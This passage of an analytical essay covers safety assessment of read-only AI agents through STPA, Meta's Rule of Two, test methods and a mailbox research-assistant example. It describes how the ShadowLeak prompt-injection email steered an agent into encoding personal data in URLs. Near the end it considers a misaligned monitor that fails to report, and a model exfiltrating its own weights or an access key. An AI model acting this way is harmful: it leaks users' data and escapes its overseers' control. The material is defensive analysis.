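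An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. The analyst then diagrams who controls what and what information each controller receives, and considers four ways each decision could be unsafe. The table applies these four ways to a school's decision to ask for armed police after a gun alert.

| How the decision could be unsafe | Example |
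|---|---|
| Not made when needed | Staff dismiss an alert about a real gun |
| Made in the wrong circumstances | The principal asks for police after safety staff have cancelled the alert |
| Made too early, too late or in the wrong order | Someone asks for police before anyone has checked the picture |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The request still stands after staff learn that there is no gun |

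Finally, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. People may never receive the information they need, or may receive it and overlook it. Both happened at Kenwood High School, where the principal missed the cancellation and the responding officers never learned of it. The analysis leads to a requirement that nobody request armed police because of a cancelled alert. A school could meet this requirement by letting only the safety office request them, although this would cause delay if the office did not answer.

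Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so this is not a neutral assessment. STPA assumes worst-case conditions and doesn't estimate how likely they are, so an analyst needs another way to rank the results.

The method works for systems that only advise. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool that helps engineers analyse safety. The paper identifies hazards such as a report emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered description that steers the tool's analysis.

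Doshi and colleagues turn the results of STPA into rules that software outside the model can enforce. The software blocks some actions, requires others, allows others without asking, and refers doubtful cases to the user. For the calendar assistant, it would keep private details out of emails unless the user agreed, and make sure every attendee heard about a change. The researchers checked such rules on a mathematical model of the assistant. They searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed length and found leaks without the rules but none with them. They had not yet built the software for a working agent.

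### Comparison with a world without the system

A system's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Zhang and Jiang use a simpler test, in which an agent harms its owner if its actions leave the owner worse off than before. That test works for a deleted file, but it can mislead when other things are also changing.

Suppose a library's web pages take 1.0 seconds to load in August and 1.6 seconds in September, after a research agent starts reading them. At a similar library that blocks the agent, the load time rises from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds because term has begun. The agent probably caused only about 0.1 seconds of the first library's 0.6-second increase.

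The analyst also has to decide what would replace the system. A patrol robot adds a risk of collision to an empty car park, but it may reduce that risk if the alternative is a guard in a van.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for limiting the damage from prompt injection. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
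- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta and on a 2019 guideline for Chromium browser programmers. Willison explains in *Chromium Docs* (2025) that their code may combine at most two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

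Property C improves on the distinction between reading and writing because fetching a page from an outside site counts as communication. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details. Its developers let it open only web addresses from trusted sources, and none that it has constructed itself.

Willison (2025) praised the rule in *New prompt injection papers* but objected that an agent with only A and C could still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B cannot reach anything critical to its user's security. Meta also changed its label for combinations of two properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

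This reply protects the user but not other people. Another of Meta's examples, a research assistant with A and C, may send large numbers of requests to arbitrary addresses. It would comply with the rule even if it overloaded a small archive or filled a stranger's wiki with messages. If the calendar assistant read only its user's own entries, it would lack A and so comply too, but it could still reveal the medical appointment.

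Meta notes that the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes or misinformation in its answers. It also leaves out a robot's movement, false alarms and changes in someone's tastes. These limits are reasonable for a rule about prompt injection, but compliance does not prove that a system is harmless.

### Worked example: a mailbox and the web

Suppose a company gives 2,000 employees a research assistant that can search their mailboxes, fetch web pages and answer in a chat window. It cannot send email, fill in forms or change files. A risk rating based on permissions would probably be low, since both tools are read-only. Under the Rule of Two, however, the assistant has all three properties, because it can read private mail, take in untrusted content and send data out in the URLs it fetches. These abilities also make up the lethal trifecta.

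Radware's *ShadowLeak* explains how the company got past the safeguards of ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in 2025. OpenAI has since blocked the attack. Simple instructions to send an employee's details to an outside web address failed. The email that worked posed as a note about restructuring, told the agent to keep trying, and asked it to encode the details, supposedly for security. The encoding disguised the personal data in the address. Radware reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI quotes an email with much the same wording and puts its success rate at 50%, but even that is far too high when anyone can send email to the mailbox.

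The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen them in its own network logs. Running an assistant on the company's computers would make its requests visible to the company's security staff, but also to the company's internet provider. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that research agents visit 70 to 140 sites for each question. An observer who saw only which sites an agent visited, and when, could recover over 73% of the content of users' questions, by the researchers' own similarity measure. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN or other tool that hides which sites the agent visits.

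At full scale, if each employee asks five questions a day and each question leads to 100 site visits, the assistant will make a million visits a day. If an attacker sends the same malicious email to everyone and it works on only 1% of mailboxes, 20 employees will lose data.

The most important control limits which addresses the assistant may open. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one that uses a list of public web addresses, collected by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. The agent may automatically open any address that exactly matches one on the list. For any other address, it must look for a different site or get the user's approval. OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere.

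| What leaves, and who receives it | Possible harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page addresses, to website owners | Theft of private email | Automatically open only addresses already known to be public | The choice between public pages can still reveal something |
| Search terms, to the search provider | Exposure of a secret deal | Research sensitive topics in a session without mailbox access | The employee may type the secret into the question |
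| Sites visited and their timing, to the internet provider | Exposure of what employees are researching | Send traffic through a VPN | The VPN's operator can see the pattern |
| Load, to websites | Slow pages for other visitors | Share copies of pages and limit requests to each site across all employees | The limit may still be too high for a weak server |
| Answers, to employees | Payment to a fraudster after a planted email changes a supplier's bank details | Confirm new bank details by phoning a number already on file | A busy employee may skip the call |

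The channel-based rating is high without these controls, because one email could expose many people's private data and nobody can undo the exposure. With the controls, the company might reasonably give the assistant to most employees. It might still deny web access to the team that plans takeovers, because even a company's name in a search is sensitive for that team.

### A patrol robot, an alarm system and a recommender

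A patrol robot's outputs include its movement, the space it occupies and its recordings. These may reach pedestrians, drivers and the police, and a hijacker could influence all three outputs through the network connection. At full scale, several robots may meet in one corridor. The operator could cap the robot's speed in the motor controller, delete video quickly and test collisions with a child-sized dummy, including with the dummy against a wall. Even with these measures, a driver may brake suddenly to avoid the robot.

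An alarm system sends pictures and warnings to people who can search or arrest someone. Because real events are rare, the operator should estimate false alarms across all cameras rather than rely on a short demonstration. Unannounced drills (without real police) could test whether people notice a cancelled alert. The system will still miss some real threats.

A recommender's main output is the order of posts, which reaches both its users and the people who write posts, who learn from it what gets attention. Source-to-sink analysis finds little here because harm doesn't require a leaked secret or an attacker. The company could avoid rewarding the recommender for changing users' opinions. It could also compare randomly chosen users with and without the ranking, although this comparison, like the Meta experiments, would miss effects on what people write.

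### How to test a "read-only" claim

A logging server is a website that testers control and that records every request it receives. Testers ask the agent to do ordinary research on the site, then look for private data in the addresses it requested. They can also include a harmless link labelled "delete" to see if the agent follows it. But the server records only what reaches it, so it cannot detect data sent to other sites.

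Testers can trace a leak by planting marker data, such as an invented customer's name, in the mailbox and searching the server's records for it. A simple search would have missed Radware's encoded data and the name that Claude spelled out one link at a time. A better test runs the agent on two mailboxes that are identical except for the secret. If the agent's requests differ more between the two mailboxes than between repeated runs on the same one, the secret is probably influencing them. This approximates noninterference in practice, but it covers only the secrets and tasks that testers thought to include.

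Clean results can also give false confidence. If 300 independent runs produce no leak, the true rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 100 leaks a day at 10,000 questions a day. Deliberate attackers are even harder to allow for, because they change their methods when one fails. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper described by Willison, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each one succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

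Load tests send increasing traffic to a copy of a website until it slows down. They should include pages that take a lot of computing to produce, since a test on stored copies of popular pages would overestimate the site's capacity. They cannot show how much traffic a stranger's server can handle.

Trials that compare outcomes with and without the system can detect changes in behaviour that no server log would show, but they are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose an alarm system causes one wrongful police search a year for every 10,000 students. A year-long trial covering 5,000 students would have about a 60% chance of recording none.

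Staged deployment releases the system to a small share of users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. It limits the damage from an unexpected problem but may not reveal one that appears suddenly at a larger scale. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents reading comparison pages, a tenth of them would keep the server about 15% busy and slow it very little, but all of them would overload it. A few weeks at each stage also won't reveal slow effects, such as doctors losing skills they no longer practise.

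### Whether this rates everything as dangerous

This procedure would not classify a weather app as a threat merely because it affects something, as every system does. Leveson and Thomas explain that being in flight can lead to a crash but isn't a hazard in STPA, because an aircraft has to fly to serve its purpose. Likewise, "the agent sends a request" is not a hazard, but "the agent sends private data to someone who should not have it" is. Leveson and Thomas also suggest keeping the initial list to about seven to ten hazards, which prevents an analyst from listing every logged event.

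An effect deserves more attention if it is severe, hard to reverse, widespread, or falls on people who gain nothing from the system. These considerations lead to some practical rules:

- Ignore an effect that would be trivial and easy to undo even at full scale, such as one extra line in a log.
- If the harm is moderate and reversible, such as a slow website, monitor it and be ready to stop.
- If the harm is severe and irreversible, such as a leaked medical history, put a control in place before release, even if the leak is unlikely.
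- If outsiders bear the harm, give them a way to refuse or complain, and don't treat the users' benefits as compensation.

Engineers sometimes rank hazards with a risk priority number. Berger's *STPA Guide* includes this method in a tutorial that uses an autonomous work machine as its example. The number is usually the product of scores from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A hazard that scores 10 for severity, 1 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection gets 40, the same as one that scores 2, 5 and 4, although only the first may kill someone. An analyst should therefore also look at the severity score separately.

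Rating too many systems as dangerous also causes problems. If the research assistant asked for approval before each visit to a site, an employee with five questions would see 500 requests a day. Answering them at five seconds each would take about 42 minutes, and the employee would probably develop alert fatigue. Employees might also paste their email into another chatbot that has no controls at all. In a hospital, a long approval process could delay an alert that saves lives. Doshi and colleagues would ask users to confirm an action only when it might lead to a real loss.

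### When passive channels could matter for catastrophic risk

A passive system could contribute to a catastrophe if the people who act on its output can cause one. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that only watched for missile launches reported several from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the reports to be a false alarm. An AI system in the same role would be observe-only, but its errors could contribute to a nuclear war. The danger would be greater if other warning systems used the same model and made the same mistake, because officers might treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

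An AI company might also use one model to monitor another for dangerous behaviour. If the monitor failed to report it, through error or because it was misaligned itself, the company might release a dangerous system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to analyse how people could lose control of advanced AI. One of its requirements is that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A company that relaxed its oversight of a very capable model because its tools were read-only could break that requirement.

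How much data a channel can carry matters too. Suppose a model with one terabyte of files wanted to copy itself to an outside server. The transfer would take about 53 years through pages of 27 links like Paul's, at 1,000 fetches a second. If the model could put 200 characters of its choice in each address, it would take about 97 days, and a company would still have to overlook more than eight billion requests. However, the model could leak an access key in a few dozen fetches, and that key might open a much faster route. Agents can also use small messages to coordinate, as those on the German wiki did.

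Most passive systems have no plausible route to catastrophe. A restaurant recommender can ruin a small business, and a patrol robot can badly injure someone, but neither can easily cause harm on a much larger scale. These systems still need ordinary safety and privacy controls. The research assistant would normally be in the same category, but a company should reassess it before connecting it to the mailboxes of people who run a power grid or guard an AI model's files.
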